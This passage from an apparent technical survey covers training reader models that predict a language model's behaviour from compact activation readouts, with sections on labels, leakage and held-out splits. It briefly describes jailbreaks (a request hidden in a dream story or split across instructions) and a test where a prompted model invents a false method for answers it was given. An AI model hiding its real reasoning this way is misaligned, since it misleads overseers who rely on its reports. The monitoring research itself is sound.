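| Trajectories of "Yes" and "No" | 0.03 | 62% | 81% | 1.13 |
| Final logits of "Yes" and "No" | 0.78 | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| One final logit per layer of the model | 0.08 | 84% | 73% | 1.51 |
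| Two final logits per layer | 0.05 | 85% | 81% | 1.27 |
| Fifteen final logits per layer | 0.02 | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |
| Two per layer, with only the top 20 visible | 0.08 | 45% | 66% | 1.58 |

The final logits of "Yes" and "No" contain very little information about the scene. The paper says noise can be predicted with high accuracy from these two numbers, but the error only falls from 1.00 to 0.78. With one logit per layer, about 30 to 40 numbers, a linear probe identifies the object's colour almost as well as it does from the full activations. The probes also recovered the object's colour and size, though less accurately, on the many questions that didn't mention them.

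The photographs gave similar results. When the question was about something else, a probe on Qwen3-VL-8B's activations could tell with 94 per cent accuracy whether the photograph contained a person. With two logits, its accuracy was 50 per cent, which is chance. Accuracy rose to 73 per cent with two logits per layer and 92 per cent with thirteen per layer.

Two trajectories contain as many numbers as two final logits per layer, so the comparison is fair. On the CLEVR scenes, the final logits were better for colour, the two were equal for size, and the trajectories were better for counting other objects. The trajectories also did better with a stronger reader. A linear probe on the trajectories detected people in the photographs 75 per cent of the time, but a small convolutional network, which can use patterns across neighbouring layers, reached 90 per cent.

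The larger sets of logits are less compact than they look. Fedzechkina and colleagues chose one set of tokens for the whole dataset, so looking up their scores requires access to the full list. Commercial services often reveal only the 20 highest scores for each answer. When the team simulated this limit by replacing every other score with the lowest visible one, accuracy on colour fell from 85 to 45 per cent, which is still well above chance.

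All of these probes recovered properties of the input, whereas a reader model has to predict behaviour, and a readout can allow one without the other. The models answered "Yes" or "No" according to which had the higher logit, so a reader given only those two logits could predict every answer correctly with almost no information about the image. The object's size was easy to recover from the larger readouts but had no bearing on most answers. A reader of a text model might also score well because its readout describes the prompt in enough detail for the reply to be inferred from that description.

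### How many features to keep

The obvious way to choose how many features to keep is to measure how well they reconstruct the activations. Munigety trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on activations from the tenth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, taken at the last token of 2,000 of the "Mary and Tom" prompts. On average, about 87 features were active per prompt. Munigety then rebuilt each prompt's activations from only its *K* strongest features. One feature explained 25 per cent of the variance, ten explained 84 per cent and twenty 95 per cent.

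On this curve, 16 features would be a reasonable compromise. But the prompts all followed the same template, and the autoencoder had trained on nothing else. Activations from ordinary text vary far more, so the same number of features would probably explain much less.

Variance is also a poor proxy for behaviour. Munigety picked out 15 features that were strong when a particular name was the right answer and weak when the same name was the wrong one. Together they explained only 31 per cent of the variance, although the model's whole task was to choose between the names. With all 15 removed, the model still ranked the right name above the wrong one on 98 per cent of prompts, so other features must have carried the same information.

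A readout can explain most of the variance in a model's activations and still omit the information a reader model needs to predict behaviour. Suppose the activations vary along two independent directions, one for the topic of the prompt, with a variance of 99, and one for whether the model will refuse, with a variance of 1. A readout that keeps only the topic explains 99 per cent of the variance but contains no information about refusal. Selecting the strongest features has the same problem, because a weak feature that determines the behaviour may rank too low to be included.

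A researcher could instead fix a list of relevant features in advance, which would make the readout smaller still, but the list may suit only the prompts used to choose it. Munigety tried eight names that the autoencoder had not seen in training, and none of the ten most name-selective features was the strongest for any of them. Three other features were strongest instead, including one shared by Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate. The original list would have left out all three. Even a reader that received the shared feature would have needed more information to tell those four names apart.

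### Equal error, different losses

Two autoencoders can keep the same number of features and reconstruct activations equally well, yet lose different information. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* proves this with an example small enough to check by hand. Two reconstructions have the same squared error and number of active features. The first changes a linear readout's predictions for one target but not for another, and the second does the opposite.

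The paper also works out why squared error is a poor guide, in a simplified setting where compression can only drop whole directions from the activations. Call the total squared size of the activations along a direction *s*. Dropping that direction adds *s* to the squared error, but it changes the predictions of linear readouts by

(*s* / (*s* + *c*))²

where *c* depends on how strongly the readouts penalise large weights. Take *c* = 1. A direction with *s* = 100 costs ten times as much squared error as one with *s* = 10, but the corresponding costs to linear readouts are 0.98 and 0.83, which are nearly the same. Once a direction is large enough to read, making it larger hardly matters to a linear reader. An ordinary autoencoder still gives most of its attention to the largest directions.

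The proposed remedy adds a second term to the training objective, which penalises changes in what linear readouts would predict. The paper tested this on GPT-2 small with dictionaries of 16,384 features, of which about 32 were active per token. In three matched pairs of autoencoders, the new objective reduced distortion of the readouts by 10.6 to 11.4 per cent and also reduced squared error very slightly. The new autoencoders did clearly better than the ordinary ones on 67 to 69 per cent of the randomly chosen targets, and clearly worse on 9 to 10 per cent.

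This matters for reader models because the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the features, so a linear reader given the features and their strengths can compute any linear readout of the reconstruction. In the paper's separate test on synthetic data, specifying in advance which family of targets the autoencoder should protect reduced median distortion for that family by 25 per cent. A researcher studying refusals could try the same with targets related to refusal.

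But the reconstructions that preserved readouts didn't preserve behaviour as well as those from the ordinary autoencoders. With them put back into GPT-2 small, the model was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate at choosing the right name. These GPT-2 results all come from one layer, and the paper leaves testing whether the gain in readouts holds in other layers and model families to future work.

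### Strengths or on/off values

Recording only whether each feature is active makes a readout shorter and easier to read, but it also merges cases that differ only in degree. In the invented refusal example from the start, the instructions feature had a strength of 5 for the request for a bread recipe and 1 for the request for a stranger's address, and every other feature was at zero. The target model answered the first request and refused the second, but their on/off readouts are identical, so no reader could tell them apart.

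One reason to consider it anyway is that many features make sense only when they are strongly active, as Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) point out in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*. One feature in SmolLM2-135M, a very small open model, responded to documentation inside Python code in the top 70% of its range and to a variety of unrelated text below that. Quirke et al. worried that ordinary autoencoders hide uninterpretable information in the exact activation strengths.

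Their solution was to train networks whose features can only be 0 or 1. Most of their tests used transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but predict the output of one component of the model from its input. On average the on/off features were easier to interpret, but the target model's predictions got worse when the team replaced its components with these networks. Some on/off features were active extremely often, one of them on more than half of all tokens, whereas no ordinary feature was active on more than 10 per cent. These frequent features were mostly uninterpretable, and when the team weighted each feature by how often it was active, the on/off versions were often less interpretable than the ordinary ones.

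Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information previously held in weak activations had moved into the frequent features. The entropy of on/off features is consistent with this. A feature that is active half the time can carry a full bit per token, while one active on one token in 2,048 carries about 0.006 bits on average. A network that can no longer use activation strengths can therefore carry more information by using frequent features.

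The results are more encouraging for a reader model. In probes that could use only a few features, the on/off features scored higher at three of the four layers tested, by 6.6, 3.5 and 1.7 points, but 4.9 points lower at the first layer. The paper's text says they did worse before further fine-tuning, which doesn't match its results table. Each figure is based on only three training runs, and results varied widely between runs at some layers. The paper doesn't recommend on/off features for most purposes.

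All of this concerns networks trained with on/off features from the start. Discarding the strengths from an ordinary autoencoder after training causes the losses without giving the network a chance to adapt. The Python feature would count the same whether it had responded to code or to something unrelated. Rounding the strengths is a safer compromise. Quirke and colleagues cite work by Ayonrinde and colleagues that stores each strength in 8 bits, which adds 128 bits per token for 16 features.

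### Combining tokens

A simple reader such as logistic regression needs an input of fixed length, but prompts vary in length, so the researcher has to pool the tokens' features into one list. At 16 features per token, a 16-token passage has up to 3,131 bits of on/off information. A pooled list of the features that appeared anywhere in the passage, at most 256, has up to about 2,155 bits. The list no longer shows which features occurred together or in what order, so "the user threatened the assistant" and "the assistant threatened the user" could easily produce the same list.

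With averaging, a reader could easily miss a feature that is strong at only a few tokens. For example, a strength of 6 at one token in a thousand averages out to 0.006. Quirke and colleagues describe another rule, by Gallifant and colleagues, which keeps the strongest features at each token, adds up each feature's strengths across tokens and records the feature as present if its total passes 1. This rule would record a feature with a strength of 0.3 at each of four tokens, but not one that reaches 0.9 at a single token.

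Taking the maximum preserves brief, strong signals but also produces more false alarms. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a maximum over yes-or-no values by flagging a reply if any of 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. If each description had a 0.1 per cent chance of a false mention, this rule would wrongly flag 4.9 per cent of replies. It flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The team treats this 4 per cent as an approximate noise floor. They call the rule arbitrary and use its results only to compare one set of replies with another.

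A reader that accepts sequences doesn't need pooling. Huang and colleagues turn each token's features back into a vector and feed the sequence of vectors to a language model.

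## Training a reader to predict the model's behaviour

Training a reader is ordinary supervised learning. Most mistakes that spoil a reader score happen earlier, when the researcher decides what counts as the behaviour and which activations to store.

### The steps

1. Define the behaviour precisely enough that two people would label the same reply the same way. For refusal, the definition has to cover replies that apologise and then help anyway.
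2. Run the target model on a large set of prompts and record its replies. Keep the system prompt, the length limit and the temperature (which sets how random the replies are) fixed, because changing them changes the behaviour.
3. Store a readout for each prompt, using only tokens that come before the reply.
4. Choose a loss that fits the label.
5. Train the reader, with validation data to decide when to stop and which settings to keep.
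6. Freeze the reader, along with everything else that affects its predictions, and test it on held-out data.

Log-loss is the natural choice when the behaviour has a few fixed outcomes, since it converts directly into bits. It works less well when a language-model reader answers in sentences, because the loss covers every token of the reference answer. If the reference answer is "The model refuses", a reader that assigns high probability to "It will decline" instead has a high loss even though it predicts the behaviour correctly. Comparing the reader's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" avoids this problem.

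Even then, the reader may favour one of the two words. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that readers based on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. One of them was only 50 per cent accurate at detecting sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, from activations over a model's written reasoning. But when a sycophantic case was paired with a non-sycophantic one, the reader leaned more towards "Yes" on the sycophantic case 83 per cent of the time. It could therefore distinguish the cases fairly well, but its cut-off between "Yes" and "No" was badly placed. A researcher can correct this before the test by fitting a new cut-off to the validation data.

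The wording of the question is one of the things to freeze. Huang and colleagues found that their results depended on it, so in one experiment they tried three wordings and reported the best for each method and type of prompt. They chose these wordings on the same cases they used for the reported results, which inflates every method's score, perhaps by different amounts. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each of their secret-keeping tasks and chose between them on separate validation prompts, which is safer.

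### Keeping the answer out of the readout

A language model uses its activations at each token to choose the next token. The activations at the prompt's last token are therefore computed before any of the reply is written, while those at the reply's first token are computed with that token as input. If the whole reply is "No", a readout taken one position too late contains the answer, and the reader can score perfectly by recognising a word the target model has already written.

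It is easy to include features from the reply by mistake, because researchers often save whole transcripts and compute the activations afterwards. Doing so is safe in itself, since each token in a standard language model can draw only on earlier ones, and the prompt's activations are therefore the same whether or not a reply follows. But a program that takes features from the last token of the transcript, or averages them over all of it, will include the reply.

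With longer replies, it is harder to place the boundary between what the reader sees and what it predicts. A reply that begins "I'm sorry, but" is very likely a refusal, and a model that reasons in writing often states its answer well before the end. Reading partway through can still be useful, for example in a monitor that stops harmful replies early. The label should then cover only what the model does after that point, and any text-only predictor used for comparison should be given the reply so far.

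*Building Better Activation Oracles* describes training data that follow this rule. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a passage of the target model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the later part. The reader must answer from activations over the earlier part. Sonnet is instructed to choose questions that are hard to answer from the earlier text alone but might be answerable from its activations. The activations may still not contain the answer, since Sonnet can only guess what is in them.

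### Choosing the label

The label that takes the least compute is one sampled reply per prompt. If the target model refuses a certain prompt 70 per cent of the time, even a perfect reader will be right about only 70 per cent of sampled replies to it, with an average loss of 0.88 bits. A reader trained with log-loss on enough prompts can still learn the right refusal probability from these labels, but its score will reflect both its mistakes and the target model's randomness.

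The target model's full output distribution separates them. If *p* is the target model's distribution and *q* the reader's, the loss for a prompt becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence

*D*(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ (*p*(*y*) / *q*(*y*))

A reader that gives a 60 per cent chance of refusal to the prompt above has a loss of 0.03 bits on this measure. On sampled replies its average loss would be 0.91 bits, of which 0.88 bits come from randomness that no reader could predict. A score on full distributions therefore measures how well the readout predicts the model's tendencies. The target model already computes these probabilities for the next token, but for a property of a long reply the researcher has to estimate them from repeated samples. If a prompt's true refusal rate is 70 per cent, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

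Resampling can also distort the labels. Huang and colleagues tested whether their reader could predict that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was about to comply with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get help that a model would normally refuse. They sampled replies to each jailbreak until one succeeded, and dropped the few that had failed after ten attempts. If the model complied with a prompt only 20 per cent of the time, ten attempts would still produce at least one success in 89 per cent of cases, and the test would count the prompt as one the model complies with. The test also contained no refusals, so a reader that always reported the harmful request would have scored 100 per cent. The test therefore measures how often the reader detects the request, but not whether it can distinguish compliance from refusal.

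A yes-or-no property of the reply is the most convenient label for a small readout. Another language model usually judges whether each reply has the property, so the score measures how well the readout predicts the judge's verdict. If the judge mislabels 5 per cent of replies at random, a reader that always predicts the real behaviour will be scored as only 95 per cent accurate, and its loss can't go below 0.29 bits. Consistent errors are more dangerous because a reader can learn them. For example, if the judge labels every apology as a refusal, a reader trained on those labels will learn to predict apologies.

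Some questions are about something less visible than a reply, such as what the model assumes about its user. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, answer these questions by observing what they call revealed beliefs. For example, to find out which gender the target model has assumed, they add a request for advice on what to wear to a friend's wedding, sample replies, and ask GPT-4.1-mini which gender each reply assumes.

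Choi and colleagues used this method to build SynthSys, a dataset covering 80 attributes of users. Each case has a system prompt that reveals an attribute, such as "The user is a mother of 2 children", and a user's question whose best answer depends on that attribute. Each label is the average of the judge's probabilities over two replies and up to ten orderings of the answer options. They kept only cases in which the judge's top answer matched the system prompt and was more probable than it was without the system prompt. This left 78,964 cases for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

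This filter makes the labels more reliable, but it also makes the model's belief and the system prompt agree in every case. A reader that recovers the system prompt from the activations will therefore score as well as one that has found the belief. Choi and colleagues could separate the two on PRISM, a collection of real conversations with people who had also filled in a survey. Their reader, which took full activations, matched the model's revealed belief about gender in 73 per cent of cases and the user's own answer in 61 per cent, so it was evidently following the model's belief more closely than the truth. They could run this test for only one attribute and one model, because most follow-up questions pushed the model towards a particular answer. When they asked for a story about the user in the third person, for example, the main character was almost always a woman.

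Labels can also come from experiments on the target model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) train readers to predict whether the model's answer would change, and to what, if someone deleted a hint from the prompt or replaced some activations with those from another prompt. They get the correct answers by making the changes and running the model. Unlike a good score on ordinary replies, a good score on these questions is evidence that the reader can predict the effects of an intervention.

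### Readers of the full activations

The readers that answer free-form questions grew out of a method that uses no compact readout. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) train a copy of the target model to answer questions about the target model's activations. They put an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, in front of an ordinary message, run the target model on both, and pass its activations to the copy. GPT writes the questions and answers, and a question might be about the assistant's tone. They train the copy to produce GPT's answers.

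The answers describe the instruction, and the procedure doesn't check whether the target model followed it. If the model ignored the instruction and replied in plain English, the label would still describe a pirate. The abstract of *LatentQA* accordingly calls the dataset "pseudo-labeled". Karvonen and colleagues also note that some of the activations come from the assistant's reply as well as the user's message. A reader asked about the assistant's tone can then recognise it from the reply, so a correct answer describes the transcript and isn't evidence that the reader could have predicted the behaviour.

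*Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports failing to reproduce LatentQA from its released code and checkpoint. The paper omits a score for LatentQA on the grounds that a broken baseline would have made its own results look better. The problem seems to be with the release, because Karvonen, Choi, Huang and their colleagues have all trained working readers of the same kind. A more serious concern is how well such readers answer unfamiliar questions, which Barez and colleagues list among the method's technical challenges.

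Activation oracles are an attempt to solve this with more varied training. The reader's prompt names the layer that the activations came from, followed by a row of question marks as placeholders and then the question. After the reader's second layer, the method adds one of the target model's activation vectors *v* to the reader's own vector *h* at each placeholder:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖

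The scaling gives the added vector the same length as the reader's own, so the same reader can take vectors from different layers or differences between two vectors. It also discards the length of *v*, so the reader can't distinguish activations that point in the same direction but differ in length.

Karvonen and colleagues train their reader on three kinds of task: the LatentQA questions, yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification datasets, and predicting the text just before or after a run of activations. The last task needs no labels, so it can use any text. The run and the target text are each 1 to 20 tokens long and never overlap, so the reader can't succeed just by identifying the tokens whose activations it received. Training a reader of Qwen3-8B takes about 10 hours on one H100 processor.

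The variety helps even when the amount of data stays the same. With 400,000 examples in total, the mixture of all three tasks beat a mixture without text prediction on most measures, although it contained fewer questions and answers. The full set of about a million examples did better still.

One test rules out the possibility that the reader is just recovering the prompt. The researchers fine-tuned target models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave them only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". That prompt doesn't mention Maria Silva's favourite food, so any information about it has to come from the model's weights. Readers of the three open models named the right attributes about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for untrained copies. The reader of Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. These scores are low, but the readers had trained only on activations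 from the original models, which had not been fine-tuned on the biographies.

The main attraction of such readers is flexibility. A linear probe detects only the property it was trained to detect, while an activation oracle needs only a new question. But Anthropic warns in a post about the method that activation oracles may be too expressive. Suppose the target model represents several clues that a user is Irish but has not combined them. A reader trained to predict demographics might draw the conclusion itself, and a researcher would wrongly attribute it to the target model. In the worst case, the reader makes up a plausible answer. Running the reader also takes more compute than producing the activations did, because it has to generate an answer token by token for every question.

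*Building Better Activation Oracles* aims to make the answers more accurate and specific by changing how the reader is trained. On its overall score, where guessing gets 0 and higher is better, the original method scores 0.244. Replacing the LatentQA questions with the questions about later reasoning raises this to 0.310, and all the changes together raise it to 0.435. The original reader also did better with activations from more tokens. When it was asked why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning, it averaged 1.26 out of 5 from the last token alone and 2.10 from the last 50 tokens.

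Asking the reader the same question several times can filter out guesses. When the task was to name a secret word, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. Keeping only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed raised this to 94.3 per cent, but left about four cases in five without an answer. A reader score has to include these unanswered cases, because otherwise it measures performance only on the easy ones.

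### Which model to start from

The reader is usually a copy of the target model. Li and colleagues tested whether this matters by training several models to describe directions in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the readers on features from sparse autoencoders, with existing descriptions as the answers, then tested them on unseen features and on full activation vectors, a type of input not used in training.

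| Reader | New features (similarity to existing description, out of 100) | Full activations (match with true activity, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with aligned inputs | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

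The much larger 70B model did worst of the trained readers, apparently because its activations encode information differently. Li and colleagues closed most of the gap by first training a map to convert the target's activations into something close to the 70B model's own. They interpret the pattern of results as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. But compatibility between the reader's and target's activations seems to explain much of it, since converting the activations helped the 70B model so much and a sibling of the target did about as well as the target on new features.

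A bigger reader model isn't necessarily a better one. If the readout consists of raw vectors, a low score may only show that the reader could not interpret another model's vectors. A readout that lists named features and their strengths as text would make comparisons between readers fairer.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

Predictive Concept Decoders put a short list of features, which Huang and colleagues call concepts, between the activations and the reader. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the target model, and the reader starts as a copy of it. For the activation vector *a* at each token, the encoder computes

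E(*a*) = *W*_emb TopK(*W*_enc *a* + *b*_enc)

The matrix *W*_enc and the offsets *b*_enc give each of 32,768 concepts a score. TopK keeps the *k* = 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. *W*_emb holds a learned vector for each concept, and multiplying by it sums the vectors for the 16 selected concepts, weighted by their scores. The sum replaces one token in the reader's input. It only has to help the reader predict the model's behaviour, and doesn't have to resemble *a* as it would in an autoencoder.

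The reader's original weights stay fixed. Training adjusts a LoRA adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix *W*:

*W* + (α/*r*) *BA*

where *r*, the rank, is the number of columns in *B* and rows in *A*, and α sets the strength of the change. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, the adapter has 131,072 numbers to learn, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Huang and colleagues set α to 32. Changing the rank had no clear effect on how interpretable the concepts were.

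Most of the training uses web text, which is far more plentiful than questions about a model. The team cuts each passage into a prefix, a middle and a suffix. The target model reads the prefix and the middle, the encoder compresses its activations over the middle, and the reader predicts the suffix. With *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on for the suffix tokens, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ for the activations over the middle and *p*_R for the reader's probabilities, the loss is

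*L* = −Σₜ log *p*_R(*s*ₜ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₜ₋₁, E(*a*₁), …, E(*a*ₙ))

The reader receives the earlier suffix tokens but not the text of the prefix or the middle. If the prefix names a defendant and the suffix mentions her again, her name can reach the reader only through the 16 concepts at each token of the middle. The same loss trains the encoder and the adapter.

This arrangement tends to leave concepts unused. A concept outside the top 16 has no effect on the prediction, so the loss doesn't improve it, and it may never be selected again. Without a remedy, the number of concepts in use dropped substantially during training on 72 million tokens. The team therefore added an auxiliary loss, with a weight of 10⁻⁴ and a setting of 500 concepts, to bring inactive concepts back into use. A standard remedy for autoencoders would have doubled the number of passes through the reader. The team also tried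 giving all concepts vectors of equal length and starting with a large *k* that shrinks during training, which needed less computation, but neither worked.

After this pretraining, the team freezes the encoder and fine-tunes the reader on questions from SynthSys. Freezing prevents the encoder from repurposing the concepts to encode the particular attributes in the training questions.

Pretraining teaches the reader to predict the suffix a person wrote on a web page, but the target model might have continued the passage differently. If the page correctly states that 9.9 is greater than 9.11, predicting this lowers the reader's loss, even though the target model often gets the comparison wrong. A low pretraining loss is therefore evidence that the concepts contain information about the text. The reader learns to predict the target model's behaviour only in fine-tuning, where the labels come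 from the model's own replies.

An appendix to the paper tests the obvious alternative, in which the reader has to match the target model's own probabilities for each suffix token:

*L*_KL = Σₜ *D*(*p*_target ‖ *p*_R)

Huang and colleagues expected this to help, but the encoder's concepts stopped becoming more interpretable earlier than they did with the ordinary loss. The result leaves open whether the method would help reader models, because the test used only 18 million tokens and an encoder with less interpretable concepts could well be more useful for predicting what the model will do.

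*Building Better Activation Oracles* tried a related change in readers without a compact readout, replacing the web text in the prediction task with the target model's own written reasoning. The argument is that predicting web text requires knowing the preceding text but little about what the model is doing with it. The overall score rose from 0.244 to 0.274. The replacement data are also easy to generate, so a researcher who wants to predict behaviour has little reason to train only on web text.

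### With and without the bottleneck

The limit of 16 concepts helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Huang and colleagues tested their trained reader with and without the limit on user attributes that were absent from the fine-tuning questions. Without the limit, the reader received the full activations directly. Removing the limit improved accuracy after 18 million tokens of pretraining but reduced it after 36 million and 72 million. With more training, the encoder apparently learned to fit the relevant information into the 16 concepts, and the reader came to depend more on receiving it in that form.

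A reader that received its features from a frozen sparse autoencoder did poorly. This is discouraging for the design that takes the least work, training a reader on someone else's autoencoder, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder's features lacked the information. In a separate test, the team took directions in the activations that represented known concepts, such as oceans or denim, and looked up the 16 most similar features in each dictionary. Going by their descriptions, the autoencoder's features were more often directly relevant than the encoder's concepts. The autoencoder's dictionary was evidently better for a person, even though this reader did worse with it.

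In the jailbreak tests, the restricted reader did best when the harmful request was part of a story about a dream. It identified the request in 50 per cent of cases, while every other method was below 30 per cent. Another jailbreak split the request into separate words and spread them across a long set of instructions. Removing the limit of a few concepts per token more than tripled the reader's success on this jailbreak, perhaps because a request in pieces takes more concepts to represent.

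The concept limit also made the reader worse at detecting secret hints. The team asked the target model for prime numbers that it couldn't give unaided, such as the 9,950th, but included each answer in the prompt and told the model to pretend that it had worked the number out. When asked whether it had used a shortcut, the model tended to make up a clever method. The unrestricted reader was best at revealing the hint, followed closely by a LatentQA reader with the full activations. The reader with 16 concepts did poorly until it had trained on 72 million tokens. Every prompt in this test contained a hint, so, as with the jailbreaks, a reader that always answered yes would have got a perfect score.

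Huang and colleagues report that their readers consistently outperform LatentQA, but on the hints only the unrestricted version does. That version has the same architecture, training text and questions as the LatentQA reader, but it was trained under the 16-concept limit, which was lifted only for the test. It still did substantially better than the LatentQA reader on the jailbreaks. Both readers received the full activations, so the gap must come from training. Comparing a restricted reader with a LatentQA reader therefore doesn't measure how much information is lost by limiting a reader to 16 concepts.

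The reader can also leave information in the readout unused. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly judged 9.11 to be greater than 9.9, the team asked their reader what non-numerical concepts the model was considering. The reader mentioned times and dates in about 30 per cent of cases, although concepts related to dates were among the strongest in the readout in over 90 per cent. These concepts are probably relevant to the mistake, because Meng and colleagues had previously corrected it by suppressing neurons related to dates.

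Results are also hard to interpret when the size of the readout changes after training. The reader was trained on 16 concepts per token. Giving it 32 at test time improved its detection of jailbreaks, but giving it 64 sometimes made detection worse. The longer list includes everything in the shorter one, so the decline must have come from the reader's lack of training on longer lists, not from lost information. To measure how much information each extra concept adds, a researcher has to train a new reader for each readout size.

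## Testing reader capacity on held-out splits

A reader's held-out score depends on the readout, the choice of test cases, and the reader's capacity (how much it can learn). A reader that can memorise its training prompts will also do well on test prompts that closely resemble them, so such a test set favours the readers with the highest capacity.

### What each split tests

The table lists five levels at which researchers can hold out data, roughly from easiest to hardest for a reader, with examples from the refusal case.

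| Held out | Example | What is new to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| New examples | A familiar request that names a different chemical | The exact prompt |
| New prompt templates | A quiz question, after training on direct requests | The wording |
| New topics | Fraud, after training on weapons and drugs | The subject matter |
| New behaviours or question types | Whether the reply contains a warning, after training on refusals | The label |
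| New checkpoints | A later version of the target model | The model itself |

Only a reader that takes a question as input can attempt a new behaviour. Huang and colleagues tested such a reader on two held-out attributes of the user.

To test a new checkpoint, the researcher runs the updated target model on the old test prompts and records its new replies, leaving the encoder and reader unchanged. If the score falls, training a second reader on the new checkpoint helps show why. If the second reader scores well, the readout still contains the information, but in a form the old reader can't use. If it also fails, the features may no longer suit the model.

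A probe that works on familiar cases can fail on unfamiliar ones. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) probed models of bracket sequences for depth, which is the number of open brackets, and for the bracket on top of the stack, which has to close next. The test sequences were either similar to the training sequences, longer, or more deeply nested. A linear probe identified the top bracket with 100 per cent accuracy on all three. For depth, the paper tried probes of several capacities, and all of them did worse on the longer and deeper sequences than always guessing the average.

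### How near-duplicates leak

Datasets of prompts are full of near-duplicates, because people often build them by filling in templates or asking a language model for rewordings. Suppose a dataset has 100 templates with 20 prompts each, and the researcher puts a random 20 per cent of the prompts in the test set. A test prompt has no near-duplicate in the training set only if the other 19 prompts from its template are also in the test set, and the chance of that is about 0.2¹⁹, or one in 19 trillion.

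*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a set of images of data-centre hardware, measures this problem with a leakage rate. Each item *x* belongs to a group *g*(*x*) of near-duplicates. If *S* is the test set and *G*_T is the set of groups with at least one member in training, the rate is

*L* = |{*x* in *S* : *g*(*x*) in *G*_T}| / |*S*|

With a random split, 0.75 of the test images had a near-duplicate in training. Assigning each group of near-duplicates entirely to training or to test brings this share to 0 by construction. With prompts, the researcher would keep everything made from one template on the same side of the split.

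Leakage affects scores by varying amounts. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) sorts short descriptions of purchases into categories. With a random split of one dataset, a small fine-tuned language model was right on 54.0 per cent of test items whose text also appeared in training and 29.6 per cent of the others, or 43.8 per cent overall. Keeping identical items on the same side of the split reduced the overall figure to 40.4 per cent. Across 24 comparisons using simpler word-based classifiers, the leaky split overstated accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 percentage points. These figures may understate the problem, because the grouping matched only identical text and left near-duplicates on both sides.

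Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split divided a pair between the training and test sets, a probe that matched the test example to its near-identical partner got the label wrong. The probe's accuracy at the eighth layer was 24.4 per cent, well below chance. Keeping both members of each pair on the same side of the split raised it to 56 per cent.

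Leakage sometimes has little effect on a reader's score. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) audited systems that detect rule violations and found that 68 per cent of test cases shared a source rule with a training case. It scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random violation above a random compliant case. Removing the overlapping cases barely changed the AUROC (0.962 versus 0.956). In one domain it fell from 0.909 to 0.731, but only 31 cases remained there. A high leakage rate is therefore a reason to rescore the reader without the overlapping cases, but it doesn't by itself invalidate the result.

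Researchers should group prompts by origin, such as a template or source document, rather than by readout. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found that short or templated replies could produce identical averaged activations, which a random split then placed in both the training and test sets. The paper fixed this by grouping the duplicates. With a very compact readout, however, duplicates are normal. Four on/off features have only 16 possible combinations, so nearly every test readout will already have occurred in training, even if the prompts are unrelated. The same repeats would occur in ordinary use, so they are a legitimate part of the reader's score.

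*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) gives a practical way to do this, using a hash of each template's name to decide which side of the split it goes on. The hash depends only on the name, so adding data later never moves an old template. By contrast, shuffling with a fixed random seed gives a different split when the dataset grows, so a reader trained last month may have seen this month's test prompts.

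The same paper treats a nearly perfect score as a warning sign. One of its probes reached an AUROC of 0.996 on captions from two sources that differed in presentation, but only 0.730 once the presentation was made uniform. Grouping would not have fixed this, because every example contained the presentation cue. The equivalent mistake with refusals would be to take the harmful prompts from a collection of attacks and the harmless ones from ordinary chat logs. A reader could then predict refusal from the style of the collection.

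### A separate validation set

The researcher has to choose a layer, a number of features *k* and a reader, usually by trying several of each. These choices need a validation set that is separate from the test set and as far from the training data as the test set is. With 100 templates, a simple split is 60 for training, 20 for validation and 20 for the final test. For a claim about new topics, the validation topics should not appear in the training or test sets.

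A leaky validation set leads to bad choices even if the test set is clean. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* warns against using a leaky split to choose a layer, since the scores partly reflect which layers make twins easiest to match. Leakage also causes training to run far too long, because a language-model reader that has begun to memorise will keep improving on validation prompts that reword its training prompts.

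### The capacity sweep

To find out how much the score depends on the reader, the researcher fixes the readout and trains readers of increasing capacity on it. A sensible series is a linear reader, a small neural network, and a fine-tuned language model. The researcher records each reader's loss on its training data and on every held-out split.

The figures below are invented. The target model refuses 40 per cent of the prompts in each set, so a forecaster without the readout has a loss of 0.971 bits. The new prompts use unfamiliar templates but familiar topics.

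| Reader | Training loss (bits) | New prompts (bits) | New topics (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
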